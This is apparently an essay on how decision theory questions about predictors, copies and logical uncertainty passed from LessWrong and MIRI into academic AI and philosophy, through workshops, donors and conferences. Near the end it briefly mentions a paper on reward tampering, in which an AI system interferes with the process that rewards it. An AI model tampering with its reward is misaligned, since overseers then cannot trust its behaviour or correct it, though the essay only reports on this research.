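# How people, funders and institutions carried decision theory questions into academic AI

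## The decision theory questions and the two communities

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals should choose among the acts open to it. Its main schools agree about most ordinary choices. They disagree when another party can predict the agent, copy it or read its code, because the agent's choice then carries information about things the choice does not cause. Such cases are rare and somewhat contrived among people, but a computer program can exist in many copies, and another party can run it in advance or read its code.

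Around 2000, a group of people who expected machines to become far more capable than humans began working seriously on these cases. They wrote mostly on internet forums, and some of them worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. By the 2020s some of the same questions had reached computer science conferences and university labs. Several of the people who brought them there were doctoral students at the time, and donors funded the work. But philosophers and computer scientists had asked versions of these questions before the forums existed, so a question studied in a university lab did not necessarily come from MIRI.

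### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, written at MIRI, consider a version in which the players meet once, cannot communicate, and are identical deterministic programs. Each knows that the other is identical. The agent's payoffs are these:

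| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The agent's move has no causal effect on the copy's, so an agent following CDT uses the same probability *p* that the copy cooperates when evaluating both of its own options. Cooperating is then worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1, which is 1 more whatever the value of *p*. The copy reasons the same way and also defects, so each player gets 1, when each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated.

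An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest expected value when the act itself is treated as evidence. The two programs always make the same choice, so if the agent learned that it had cooperated, it would conclude that both had, which is worth 2. It would expect only 1 if it learned that it had defected, so it cooperates.

Logical decision theory is a family of rules that treat a choice as the output of a procedure that may run in several places. Here both players run the procedure. If it outputs "cooperate", both cooperate and the agent gets 2; if it outputs "defect", both defect and the agent gets 1. This agent cooperates too, but it decides by working out what would follow if the procedure had a different output, not by treating its act as evidence about the other player's choice.

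This reasoning does not require a perfect copy. If the other player matches the agent's move nine times in ten, the evidential sum is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher sum as long as the matching rate exceeds three quarters. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version with larger stakes, in which each player gets $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation, $1,000 for mutual defection, and $1,001,000 for defecting alone. These stakes lower the required matching rate to barely above one half.

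EDT and the logical theories can recommend different actions when an agent's choice is correlated with something that does not compute that choice. The standard case is the smoking lesion, an imaginary world in which smoking does not cause cancer but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A logical agent smokes because the lesion does not run its decision procedure, so choosing differently would not change whether it has the lesion. Soares and Fallenstein give another example, in which a trading program faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would lose it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the program and knows whether there is a scandal demands $100 million, but sends the demand only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or if there is a scandal and it will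 refuse. Once the demand arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an evidential agent pays. This makes it profitable to extort in the 99.6% of cases where there is no scandal.

The logical family includes timeless decision theory (TDT), updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, FDT was intended as an umbrella term for approaches like UDT. The theories sometimes recommend different actions, as TDT and UDT do in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. TDT agents refuse to pay, since an agent that has already seen heads can only lose by paying. UDT agents pay because they judge whole policies from before the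 toss, when an agent with $100 in hand can expect to end up with $5,050 if its policy is to pay and $100 if its policy is to refuse.

Many philosophers defend the causal answer in the copy case and similar cases. They hold that an agent can make the best available choice and still do badly against a predictor, because the situation rewards irrationality. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues this in *On Functional Decision Theory*, and accepts that people who choose rationally in such situations will mostly end up with less money. The underlying disagreement is about whether a decision theory should rank acts, given facts already settled when the agent acts, or ways of deciding, given that others may respond to them.

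The gap between the two sides is narrower for someone designing an agent than the philosophical dispute suggests. Soares and Fallenstein grant that a programmer who can alter one program after the copying, but before play, should make it defect. A programmer who writes the code before it is copied should make it cooperate, because both players will run that code. A causal decision theorist could accept both pieces of advice, which may be part of why computer scientists could take up the questions without first settling the dispute among philosophers.

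### Three terms

A **Newcomb-like problem** is a decision in which the outcome depends on a prediction, copy or simulation of the person or program deciding. In the original, an agent can take one or both of two boxes. The first visibly holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if a predictor that is right 99% of the time expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Under evidential decision theory, the expected value of taking only the second box is $990,000, and that of taking both is $11,000. A causal decision theorist replies that the contents are already fixed, so taking both always adds $1,000. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969. He had learnt it from the physicist William Newcomb, as Gallow recounts in *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins its history of the theory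 with Nozick's paper. By 1979 the philosopher David Lewis had shown that the prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin has the same structure. Some academic writers use the term more broadly. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) applies it wherever an act gives evidence about the world beyond its causal effects, which would include the smoking lesion problem.

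**Logical uncertainty** means assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that one has not had time to compute. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A sensible person who has not looked it up would put the probability at about 10%, but standard probability theory rules that answer out. Under the standard rules, if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the claim about the digit is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, as it implies every mathematical truth, so an ideal reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Garrabrant and colleagues, all then at MIRI, propose treating probabilities as market prices for shares that pay $1 if a statement is true, and requiring that no efficiently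 computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. They trace the difficulty to much older academic work by I. J. Good, Ian Hacking and Haim Gaifman, among others.

This applies directly to the copy case, because the copy's action is the output of a program. That output is as fixed as a digit of π, but an agent that is still deciding does not yet know it. Any logical decision theory needs some account of how to reason under that uncertainty.

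A **program equilibrium** is an equilibrium of a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program. Tennenholtz (2004) defined the concept in *Program Equilibrium* with the new internet economies in mind, where software agents would act for their owners. As Oesterheld (2018) describes it in *Robust program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz's solution to the prisoner's dilemma is for both players to submit the same short program, which cooperates if the opponent is an exact copy of it and otherwise defects. With the payoffs above, both get 2. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The solution is brittle because the program defects against any program that differs by even one character, including one that behaves identically. Readable code also doesn't guarantee cooperation, since two programs that ignore their input and always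 defect are in equilibrium too. This is an instance of a general result in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), which still builds on Tennenholtz's definition.

Here the players cooperate without anyone giving up CDT, because submitting a program has a causal effect on the opponent, whose program reads it. That made the idea easy for game theorists to accept, and they had been working on similar ideas for some time. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) lists precursors from 1984, 1988 and 1998. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits the concept to the 1988 paper, by J. V. Howard, and its further formalisation to Tennenholtz.

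### LessWrong, MIRI and their donors

The first community began on mailing lists. In January 1998 the programmer Wei Dai announced a list for discussing the idea that all possible worlds exist. The first message on SL4, a list about superintelligent AI and the future of humanity, followed in February 2000. Both dates are from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who ran SL4, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute took the name MIRI in 2013.

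Yudkowsky grew frustrated with the standard of argument on SL4 and turned to teaching people how to reason, partly hoping to find and train AI safety researchers. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers of a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2006. In February 2009, Yudkowsky's posts from the blog became the initial content of LessWrong, a new community site where any member could post and comment. The site's activity peaked between 2011 and 2013 at over 15,000 page views a day. Many core members then left for other projects or for the in-person community that had formed around San Francisco Bay.

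Decision theory ideas developed quickly on the site but were slow to reach print. On 13 August 2009 Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*. One reason he gave was that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish TDT soon. The post asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code, and to choose the output with the best logical consequences, taking into account every place in the world where that code or an equivalent runs. This approach became UDT. Dai left logical uncertainty as an open problem, using a "mathematical intuition subroutine" as a placeholder for the solution. Within a week Yudkowsky replied with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a list of starting ideas from which a reader with enough background could reconstruct TDT. One commenter under Dai's post asked how anyone was supposed to follow references to an unpublished theory.

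The institute published a paper version, Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, as a report in 2010. Some of the work was even less public. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Gary Drescher, who had written a 2006 book on related ideas, posed a new problem on a private mailing list in April 2010, and it reached LessWrong only in May 2011. MIRI opened a forum for such research in November 2014. By then it was using the name "agent foundations" for its mathematical work on idealised agents, which covered decision theory and logical uncertainty.

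Money came from individual supporters and, later, from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to give where a donation will do the most good. The largest of these donors was the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which had given MIRI over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. This funding allowed researchers to spend years on a question without holding a university post or publishing in a journal. Readers could and did object to posts within hours, but researchers didn't have to satisfy a sceptical stranger before publishing the next one. An outsider looking for the current version of a theory might have to piece it together from comment threads.

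### Academic AI

Starting work on a new question is harder in a university computer science department. A doctoral student needs an advisor willing to supervise the work. It has to produce something reviewers can check, usually a theorem or an experiment, and the most important reviewers are often those for a few large conferences with fixed deadlines. Salaries and studentships depend on grants, so someone outside the department must also think the question is worth funding.

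Journal publication is slow. Van der Hoek and colleagues submitted their article on program equilibrium to the *International Journal of Game Theory* on 8 December 2010, and the journal accepted it on 28 November 2011. But the process produces a self-contained statement that people can use without knowing its authors or their friends. Tennenholtz's definition has remained in use this way for more than twenty years.

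People who brought these questions from the forums to academia had to translate them as well as introduce them. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between MIRI researchers and Open Philanthropy staff, MIRI's Scott Garrabrant suggests that most decision theorists have not seriously considered thinking of themselves as an algorithm rather than a physical object, while the idea is obvious to LessWrong readers. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, adds that the 2017 paper on FDT left out many details because its purpose was to begin closing that gap with mainstream philosophers. Computer scientists needed less persuading, since the agents they study are algorithms, but they needed the question stated as a formal problem. Some of these questions later became part of cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems with different principals can reach outcomes that are good for all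 of them. Researchers could work on them under that name without taking a side on Newcomb's problem.

### What counts as evidence that a question travelled

Similar subject matter is weak evidence of influence. A computer scientist who works on programs that read each other's code may have got the idea from Tennenholtz without ever reading LessWrong. Other kinds of evidence are stronger, to varying degrees.

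Attendance at a meeting is the weakest evidence of influence. It shows that two people were in the same place, such as one of MIRI's workshops, but not whether either learned anything from the other. A citation shows that an author knew of a work, though authors also cite out of courtesy or because a reviewer insisted. The direction of the citation also matters. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of the MIRI circle, cites Tennenholtz, and this is evidence that an academic idea reached the forums.

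Acknowledgements are stronger evidence, because authors write them to record help they received. In the same paper, the authors state that they developed the project at a MIRI workshop in Berkeley in April 2013, and they thank Dai, Drescher and readers of LessWrong for comments. They add that one of them, Patrick LaVictoire, was partly supported by a grant from the National Science Foundation, the main American public funder of basic research. These acknowledgements connect the paper to a nonprofit, a forum and a public funder, but they don't show how much each contributed. Co-authorship between people at different institutions is stronger evidence still, because each presumably contributed to the result.

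An author's own account can explain why the person chose a question, which a list of names cannot. Caspar Oesterheld, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, told AXRP, a podcast on existential risk from AI, that such risk was most of the motivation for working on cooperative AI. But people tidy their histories in retrospect, so an account given to a sympathetic interviewer should be checked against dates and documents.

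A grant's stated purpose is the strongest evidence on the scale. The funder has normally written it before the results are in, and has backed it with money. If it names a question and the recipient then publishes on that question, the connection is unlikely to be a coincidence. A grant number alone is weaker evidence. *Inductive Coherence* (2016), a paper on logical uncertainty, credits grant 2015-144576 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology. The number identifies the funder, but one needs the grant's own description to learn what the institute hoped to achieve. Even a clear description cannot establish that the recipient would have worked on something else without the money.

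## MIRI's workshops and the Cambridge conferences

Between November 2012 and July 2018 MIRI held 27 research workshops, one in Oxford and the rest in Berkeley. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists the dates and topics of all 27 and the participants at 23. Most of those participants came from universities or companies, so the workshops are an obvious place to look for people who could have taken decision theory from the forums into academic work.

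The series began as MIRI was moving from strategy research to technical research, a change that a MIRI speaker dates to the beginning of 2013 in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). MIRI had few people to do technical research. Even at the start of 2015, its research team consisted of Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares, according to *2015 in review* (2016) by Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer.

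### Formats and attendance

Nine of the workshops were titled "Logic, Probability, and Reflection". The first seven, held through May 2014, each lasted at least a week and had between four and thirteen participants. Participants spent much of their time on what MIRI called the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle is that a program that reasons within a formal system generally cannot prove that the system's own proofs are trustworthy, so it has trouble justifying building a successor that reasons the same way. Decision theory was the main topic in September 2013 and one of two topics in May 2014.

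In the summer of 2015 MIRI tried a new format, a series of six three-day introductory workshops. Three were on logical decision theory, two on logical uncertainty, and one on how an agent can trust a successor whose exact actions it cannot predict. Four MIRI researchers attended every workshop, along with five to seven guests. At each one, the group discussed open problems in a single topic and then started projects on them.

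The four workshops of the 2016 Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI were larger and broader. MIRI counted 20 participants at three of them and 14 at the other, from institutions including Oxford, Stanford, Harvard and Google Research. Their topics were transparency, tolerance of errors, the specification of preferences, and agents whose actions affect other agents, the only topic close to decision theory. Four workshops on machine learning and AI safety followed in 2016 and 2017. At the final meeting on the list, in July 2018, seven participants from MIRI spent a weekend with five research interns from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and one unaffiliated guest.

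The table counts attendances, so a person who came to three workshops is counted three times. It uses the affiliation MIRI listed for each participant at the time, or the first one if MIRI listed two. MIRI did not publish individual names for the colloquium workshops.

| Workshops | Number | MIRI | Universities and research institutes | Companies | Other or none given | All attendances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
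| Logic, Probability, and Reflection, 2012–2016 | 9 | 20 | 50 | 16 | 4 | 90 |
| Introductory workshops, 2015 | 6 | 24 | 28 | 8 | 4 | 64 |
| Colloquium series, 2016 | 4 | – | – | – | – | 74 |
| Machine learning and AI safety, 2016–2017 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 11 | 7 | 46 |
| Others, 2016–2018 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 4 | 9 | 42 |
| Total | 27 | 75 | 104 | 39 | 24 | 316 |

A small group did much of the work at the workshops. Eight people account for 86 of the 242 attendances with names attached, and Yudkowsky and the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire each came to 17 workshops. Of the 112 people named, 71 came only once.

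The small group also came to include more MIRI staff. Yudkowsky was the only participant from MIRI at the first seven workshops, accounting for 7 of 68 attendances. When the series resumed in 2016 with two three-day meetings, MIRI staff accounted for 13 of 22 attendances. Many of them had attended earlier workshops before MIRI hired them. Fallenstein had come from Bristol, LaVictoire from Wisconsin, Jessica Taylor from Stanford, Andrew Critch from Berkeley and Soares from Google. In these years the workshops moved more researchers from universities to MIRI than from MIRI to universities.

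Malo Bourgon reports a similar result for 2015, when the introductory workshops and a three-week summer programme led directly to two job offers. One went to Scott Garrabrant, then at UCLA, who joined in December. MIRI also began paying "research associates", who worked on its problems while based at other institutions. It could afford this because it raised $1,584,109 that year. The total included $166,943 from the Future of Life Institute, which had also promised further payments as part of a three-year, $250,000 grant for agent foundations research. The only outside funder named in the workshop list is the *Artificial Intelligence Journal*, which paid part of the cost of a machine learning workshop in April 2017.

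### April 2013: cooperation by proof

The longest workshop ran for three weeks in April 2013, with twelve participants. Six of them wrote *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which fixes the main defect of Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, namely that a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

The repair is a program called FairBot. It reads its opponent's code, searches for a proof in ordinary arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. As long as arithmetic proves nothing false, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof about the other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* shows this with a 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it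 is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, each FairBot would find that the other was going to cooperate, and would cooperate too, so the statement would be true. Arithmetic can verify this reasoning from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate, and they do. The argument also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages. But FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it could safely defect and get more. A second program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the unconditional cooperator.

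The authors acknowledge that their programs need a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and that the proof searches might take intractably long. They also note that no program can do best against every opponent, since someone can always write an opponent that punishes it for an arbitrary feature of its code. They say the theorems show that a more advanced approach to decision theory is possible, but not that it is practical. Critch, who was at the April workshop, later proved a version of the theorems for programs with limited resources.

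The central idea predated the workshop. Vladimir Slepnev, a Google employee, had already proved in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate, and the authors reproduce the proof with his permission. MIRI says that participants "improved upon earlier work by LaVictoire". The workshop gave six people three weeks to turn an existing result into a general theory. The authors also write that the work was inspired by alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory proposed for Newcomb's problem, including Drescher's. The paper is therefore well-documented evidence that questions from the forums led to a formal result in a field that academics already recognised. Its academic starting point was just as important, because the authors began from programs that J. V. Howard, R. Preston McAfee and Tennenholtz had described.

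### September 2013: the theorists meet academics

Five months later, MIRI held a week-long workshop on decision theory itself. Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory, and Gary Drescher both came as independent researchers. The participants from universities included Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher at the University of Southern California, and Ilya Shpitser of the University of Southampton, who works on causal inference. Slepnev also attended. The workshop was a good opportunity for academics to learn these ideas in person, because the people who had developed them were there all week to explain them.

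The immediate results were modest. In its entry, MIRI records that participants collected well-posed problems, extended the work on cooperation by proof, made some progress on formalising updateless decision theory, and invented new puzzles such as the "Ultimate Newcomb's Problem". MIRI wrote that the results "are still being written up in various forms" and never updated the entry to name a paper.

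Three of the eleven September participants co-wrote *Robust Cooperation*, whose text dates from January 2014. Its acknowledgements list six others who gave comments, including Easwaran but not Shpitser. Easwaran had therefore read at least part of the work and responded to it by early 2014.

Easwaran later published *A classification of Newcomb problems and decision theories*, which cites both Yudkowsky's 2010 report on timeless decision theory and the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares on functional decision theory (FDT). The article sorts Newcomb-like problems by their payoffs and by the causal structure that links the act to the state of the world. It then sorts decision theories by where in that structure they place the intervention. Causal decision theory places it on the act, while FDT places it further back, on the procedure that produces the act. Philosophers can use this scheme to compare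 MIRI's theories with older ones without accepting any of them. The citations show that Easwaran knew MIRI's work, and the acknowledgement makes it plausible that the work reached Easwaran through the workshop. But Newcomb's problem was already a standard topic in philosophy, so Easwaran might well have written about it without the workshop.

### August 2015: Levinstein and "Cheating Death in Damascus"

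The last introductory workshop, on 28–30 August 2015, was the third on logical decision theory. One of its seven guests was the philosopher Ben Levinstein, who was starting a fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks to humanity's survival. In March 2017 MIRI announced that Levinstein and Soares had written a paper together (*New paper*, 2017).

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) argues for functional decision theory (FDT). The title comes from a problem that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978. In the paper's version, Death tells a traveller in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. Death is a perfect predictor and chose yesterday which city to wait in. The traveller values survival at $1,000 and can pay $1 to flee to Aleppo.

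Suppose the traveller follows causal decision theory and is 90% confident of staying, so Death is probably in Damascus. Staying is worth $100, because there is a 10% chance that Death is in Aleppo, and fleeing is worth $899. Fleeing looks better, so the traveller becomes more confident of fleeing. But that is evidence that Death went to Aleppo, which makes staying look better again. In the philosopher James Joyce's account of such deliberation, the traveller's confidence settles where the two options are equally good. If *s* is the probability of staying, this requires 1,000(1 − *s*) = 1,000*s* − 1, so *s* is 0.5005. Soares and Levinstein assume that the traveller then chooses by tossing a mental coin with that bias. Death has foreseen how the coin will land, so the traveller dies in either city, and in nearly half of cases has also paid a dollar.

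An agent following FDT treats Death's prediction as depending on the same procedure the agent is using to choose. Death will be in whichever city the procedure selects. Both choices are fatal, so the agent stays and saves the dollar. The paper then considers a harder variant by Arif Ahmed, a Cambridge philosopher, in which the traveller can also pay to choose at random in a way that Death cannot predict, which gives an even chance of survival. At the equilibrium, however, a traveller following causal decision theory already values each city at about $500, and so sees no reason to pay for the randomness.

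Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that evidential decision theory handles these cases correctly. They argue against it with a blackmail problem from Soares and Fallenstein's earlier paper, replacing the trading scandal with a rumour of termites.

Soares and Levinstein's most awkward case is Murder Lesion, an alleged counterexample to FDT. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes them both more willing to shoot someone and certain to miss. Shooting and missing is worth −30, shooting and hitting is worth 10, and not shooting is worth 0. If the lesion sometimes overrides the decision procedure, FDT leaves those occasions out of the calculation because its advice makes no difference to them. Where its advice does matter, shooting has an expected value of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so FDT recommends shooting. Soares and Levinstein concede that people who shoot may still do worse on average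 than people who don't, and attribute this to factors outside the theory's control. The reply is reasonable, but it resembles the one causal decision theorists give when they end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. FDT's advocates therefore can't just compare how people who act differently do on average, but have to say which differences a decision procedure is responsible for. Soares and Levinstein also leave open how to reason about what would follow if a procedure had an output that it cannot logically have.

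No available record shows when the collaboration began. The project that MIRI lists for the August workshop concerned the length of proofs. Malo Bourgon credits the year's work on FDT to Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares, without mentioning Levinstein. The earliest sign of Levinstein's interest is a 2016 talk in Cambridge, "Logical Decision Theory and Its Consequences", listed in *Curriculum Vitæ* (Levinstein, 2023). Talks on the Damascus paper followed in 2017. The joint work probably started between August 2015 and March 2017, though the two could have met earlier.

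Up to the summer of 2015, the papers and talks on Levinstein's CV were mostly about the theory of belief: disagreement, evidence, and how to score the accuracy of a person's probabilities. None has a title about the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. In 2016 Levinstein gave two talks on such questions, and papers followed. This change of direction soon after the workshop is better evidence of its influence than attendance alone. But Levinstein moved to the Future of Humanity Institute that same year. Stuart Armstrong, a MIRI research associate, was also at Oxford, so Levinstein may have encountered the ideas there.

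Levinstein and Soares presented *Cheating Death in Damascus* in May 2017 at the Formal Epistemology Workshop, a meeting mainly for philosophers. They acknowledged MIRI's support for the research in the conference version. *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals, accepted a revised version in 2019 and published it in May 2020 (Levinstein and Soares 2020). In the 2017 abstract, they wrote that causal and evidential decision theory faced "fatal counterexamples", but they dropped the word "fatal" from the published abstract.

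Publication gave other philosophers a version of FDT to cite and criticise. Ben Levinstein's University of Illinois page describes him as a proponent of FDT "on some days". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) still mention FDT as a rival theory. They argue that Newcomb's problem cannot expose what is wrong with evidential decision theory, because FDT gives the same verdict there.

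### The 2015 conference in Cambridge

A few months before Levinstein's visit to Berkeley, MIRI took its questions to philosophers by co-organising a conference at Newnham College, Cambridge, from 13 to 19 May 2015. The topic was agents that can predict their own decisions while making them. The other organisers were Ahmed, the philosopher Huw Price, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked with Price at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to Ahmed, in *Self-Prediction in Decision Theory and AI*, MIRI funded the event, and two philosophical charities, the Analysis Trust and the Mind Association, provided bursaries for graduate students. Registration was free. Ahmed also announced the conference on a mailing list for researchers on uncertainty in AI, so the organisers were not looking only for philosophers.

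The advertised speakers were well established in their fields and included the philosophers Joyce and Alan Hájek and the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Stuart Russell. MIRI reported afterwards that at least six talks had dealt directly with issues in its research agenda, and named five of them along with a public lecture by Russell. Soares spoke on counterfactuals, LaVictoire on decision theory and provability, and Fallenstein on how agents can trust their successors. The other two talks were by Armstrong, a MIRI research associate, and Slepnev, who had attended its workshops. All five speakers were already connected to MIRI. The conference gave them an academic audience, but their talks are not evidence that anyone there took up the questions.

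It did strengthen some useful acquaintances. Ahmed went on to edit *Newcomb's Problem*, a collection that Cambridge University Press published in 2018. It includes *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018), by Preston Greene, a philosopher at NTU who had attended MIRI's workshop on logical decision theory in June 2015. The chapter starts from a taunt that evidential decision theorists can direct at causal ones, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Greene argues that getting rich in Newcomb problems does not vindicate evidential theory, because its success does not carry over to other cases, and considers theories chosen for how well their users fare. MIRI argued for its own theories in a similar way. Greene and Levinstein, who had attended different workshops in summer 2015, published a paper together in 2020 on act consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the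 best consequences.

### Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence

Two years later Price began organising a regular series of workshops, independent of MIRI, with Yang Liu, also at Cambridge, and Stephan Hartmann of the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy. Price's two Cambridge centres, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, ran the series jointly with the Munich center. The organisers wanted to build a community of researchers who could apply decision theory to the safe development of AI. CSER credits the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Hauser-Raspe Foundation with funding the first workshop, at Trinity College in July 2017.

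The programme in Decision-AI's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence* lists ten speakers, and two of their abstracts address questions that MIRI had raised. R. A. Briggs, who had been the commentator on Levinstein's talk at the Formal Epistemology Workshop two months before, asked whether Newcomb problems occur in real life. Briggs noted that rivals to causal and evidential decision theory had recently appeared, but argued that cases where the rules disagree are rare, and that one can often handle them by changing some other part of the problem's description instead of choosing between the rules.

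Ramana Kumar gave the other talk, based on joint work with Daniel Kokotajlo. Kumar had attended two MIRI workshops and had been one of its paid associates. The abstract distinguishes the question of what the norms of rational choice are from the question of which decision procedures to install in AI systems and institutions. Kumar held that causal and evidential decision theory are clearly poor answers to the second question, whatever their merits as answers to the first. This was MIRI's view of the subject, presented so that a philosopher could accept it without giving up a position on Newcomb's problem.

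Most of the other speakers had different interests. Halpern and Pedro Ortega of Google DeepMind discussed agents with limited computing power, and several philosophers discussed causal models. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn examined reasons decision theory might have little relevance to the future of AI. The second meeting, in Munich in July 2018, covered a wider range of topics. The programme from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence includes talks on fairness in machine learning, moral judgement and causal inference. One of the eleven speakers, Johannes Treutlein of TU Berlin, compared the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems for humans and for machines. A third meeting took place in Canberra in 2019, and the pandemic prevented a fourth in Beijing.

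The main publication was a special issue of *Synthese*, a philosophy journal. *Decision Theory and the Future of AI* (Liu, Hartmann and Price, 2021) introduces its seven papers, some from the conferences and some from an open call. Two of them, Easwaran's classification and a paper by Caspar Oesterheld, concern Newcomb-like problems. Oesterheld studies an AI system that tries to maximise the score an overseer gives it. The overseer may judge an act by causal expected value while the system picks acts by evidential reasoning, or the reverse. Oesterheld shows when the system's behaviour fits each decision theory. A developer could therefore build a system with one theory in mind and get behaviour that fits the other.

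The series involved AI researchers as speakers and authors more than it placed work in AI venues. Its invitations went to an AI mailing list, and people from Google DeepMind spoke at each of the first two meetings. But the papers it collected went to a philosophy journal, as the Damascus paper and Greene's chapter had gone to philosophical publishers. MIRI's more mathematical work went to AI meetings. Soares and Fallenstein published a short version of *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* at the 2015 conference on artificial general intelligence, a specialist meeting, and other MIRI papers appeared at workshops of the large AI conference AAAI.

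The Cambridge and Munich partnership continued under the same name from 2020 to 2024. By then, its subject had moved further from Newcomb's problem. The Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy advertised a later project workshop on how AI is changing science, including questions of bias and explainability.

### From attendance to influence

The three introductory workshops on logical decision theory had 19 guests from outside MIRI, each of whom attended one. Eight of them can be connected to later work on decision theory or logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat went to work for MIRI. Garrabrant and Evan Lloyd, both from UCLA, wrote a paper together on logical uncertainty. Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell contributed to unpublished results on logical counterfactuals, meaning claims about what would follow if a program had a different output. The other three were Greene, Levinstein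 and Jan Leike. MIRI's review of 2015 and the Cambridge and Munich programmes contain no work on either subject by the remaining eleven guests.

The guests were already interested in the topic, which makes eight out of 19 a less remarkable success rate for a weekend. MIRI's usual call for participants asked for a strong mathematics background and an application, and someone who applies to spend three days on logical decision theory is already unusually curious about it. Selection was often stricter at the other workshops. Everyone at the May 2014 meeting had attended before, and MIRI (2016) called that August's meeting on decision theory a "veterans' workshop". Dai, Drescher and Slepnev had all done their best-known work on these questions before any workshop. People like these attended because they were already interested. Measuring the effect of the workshops would require comparing attendees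 with equally interested people who did not come, but MIRI's lists cover only attendees.

Some guests also moved on to other subjects in AI safety. Victoria Krakovna, Janos Kramar and Jelena Luketina each attended an introductory workshop on decision theory or logical uncertainty in 2015. All three returned in August 2016 for the first workshop on machine learning, where the topics included impact measures and the design of cost functions. The *Synthese* special issue later included a paper by Krakovna, Kumar, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter on reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that rewards it. That paper isn't about Newcomb-like problems, so including Krakovna and Kumar in a count of MIRI alumni in the issue would be misleading.

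The workshops' effect is clearest where participants worked together and left a dated record, as with the April 2013 paper. Another example comes from the first introductory workshop, in May 2015. An agent that chooses by proving statements such as "if I do this, I will get that" has difficulty evaluating acts it will not take, because a conditional with a false first half is trivially true. At the workshop, Garrabrant proposed a conjecture relating such counterfactuals to the lengths of proofs. Eisenstat, another guest that weekend, later showed that both the conjecture and a revised version were false. This is evidence that the guests exchanged ideas, though both men then joined MIRI and the result stayed on its research forum. Of the 19 guests, only Leike is on record as taking a related result to a major AI conference soon afterwards, in a paper written with two MIRI researchers.

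## Jan Leike and the grain of truth paper

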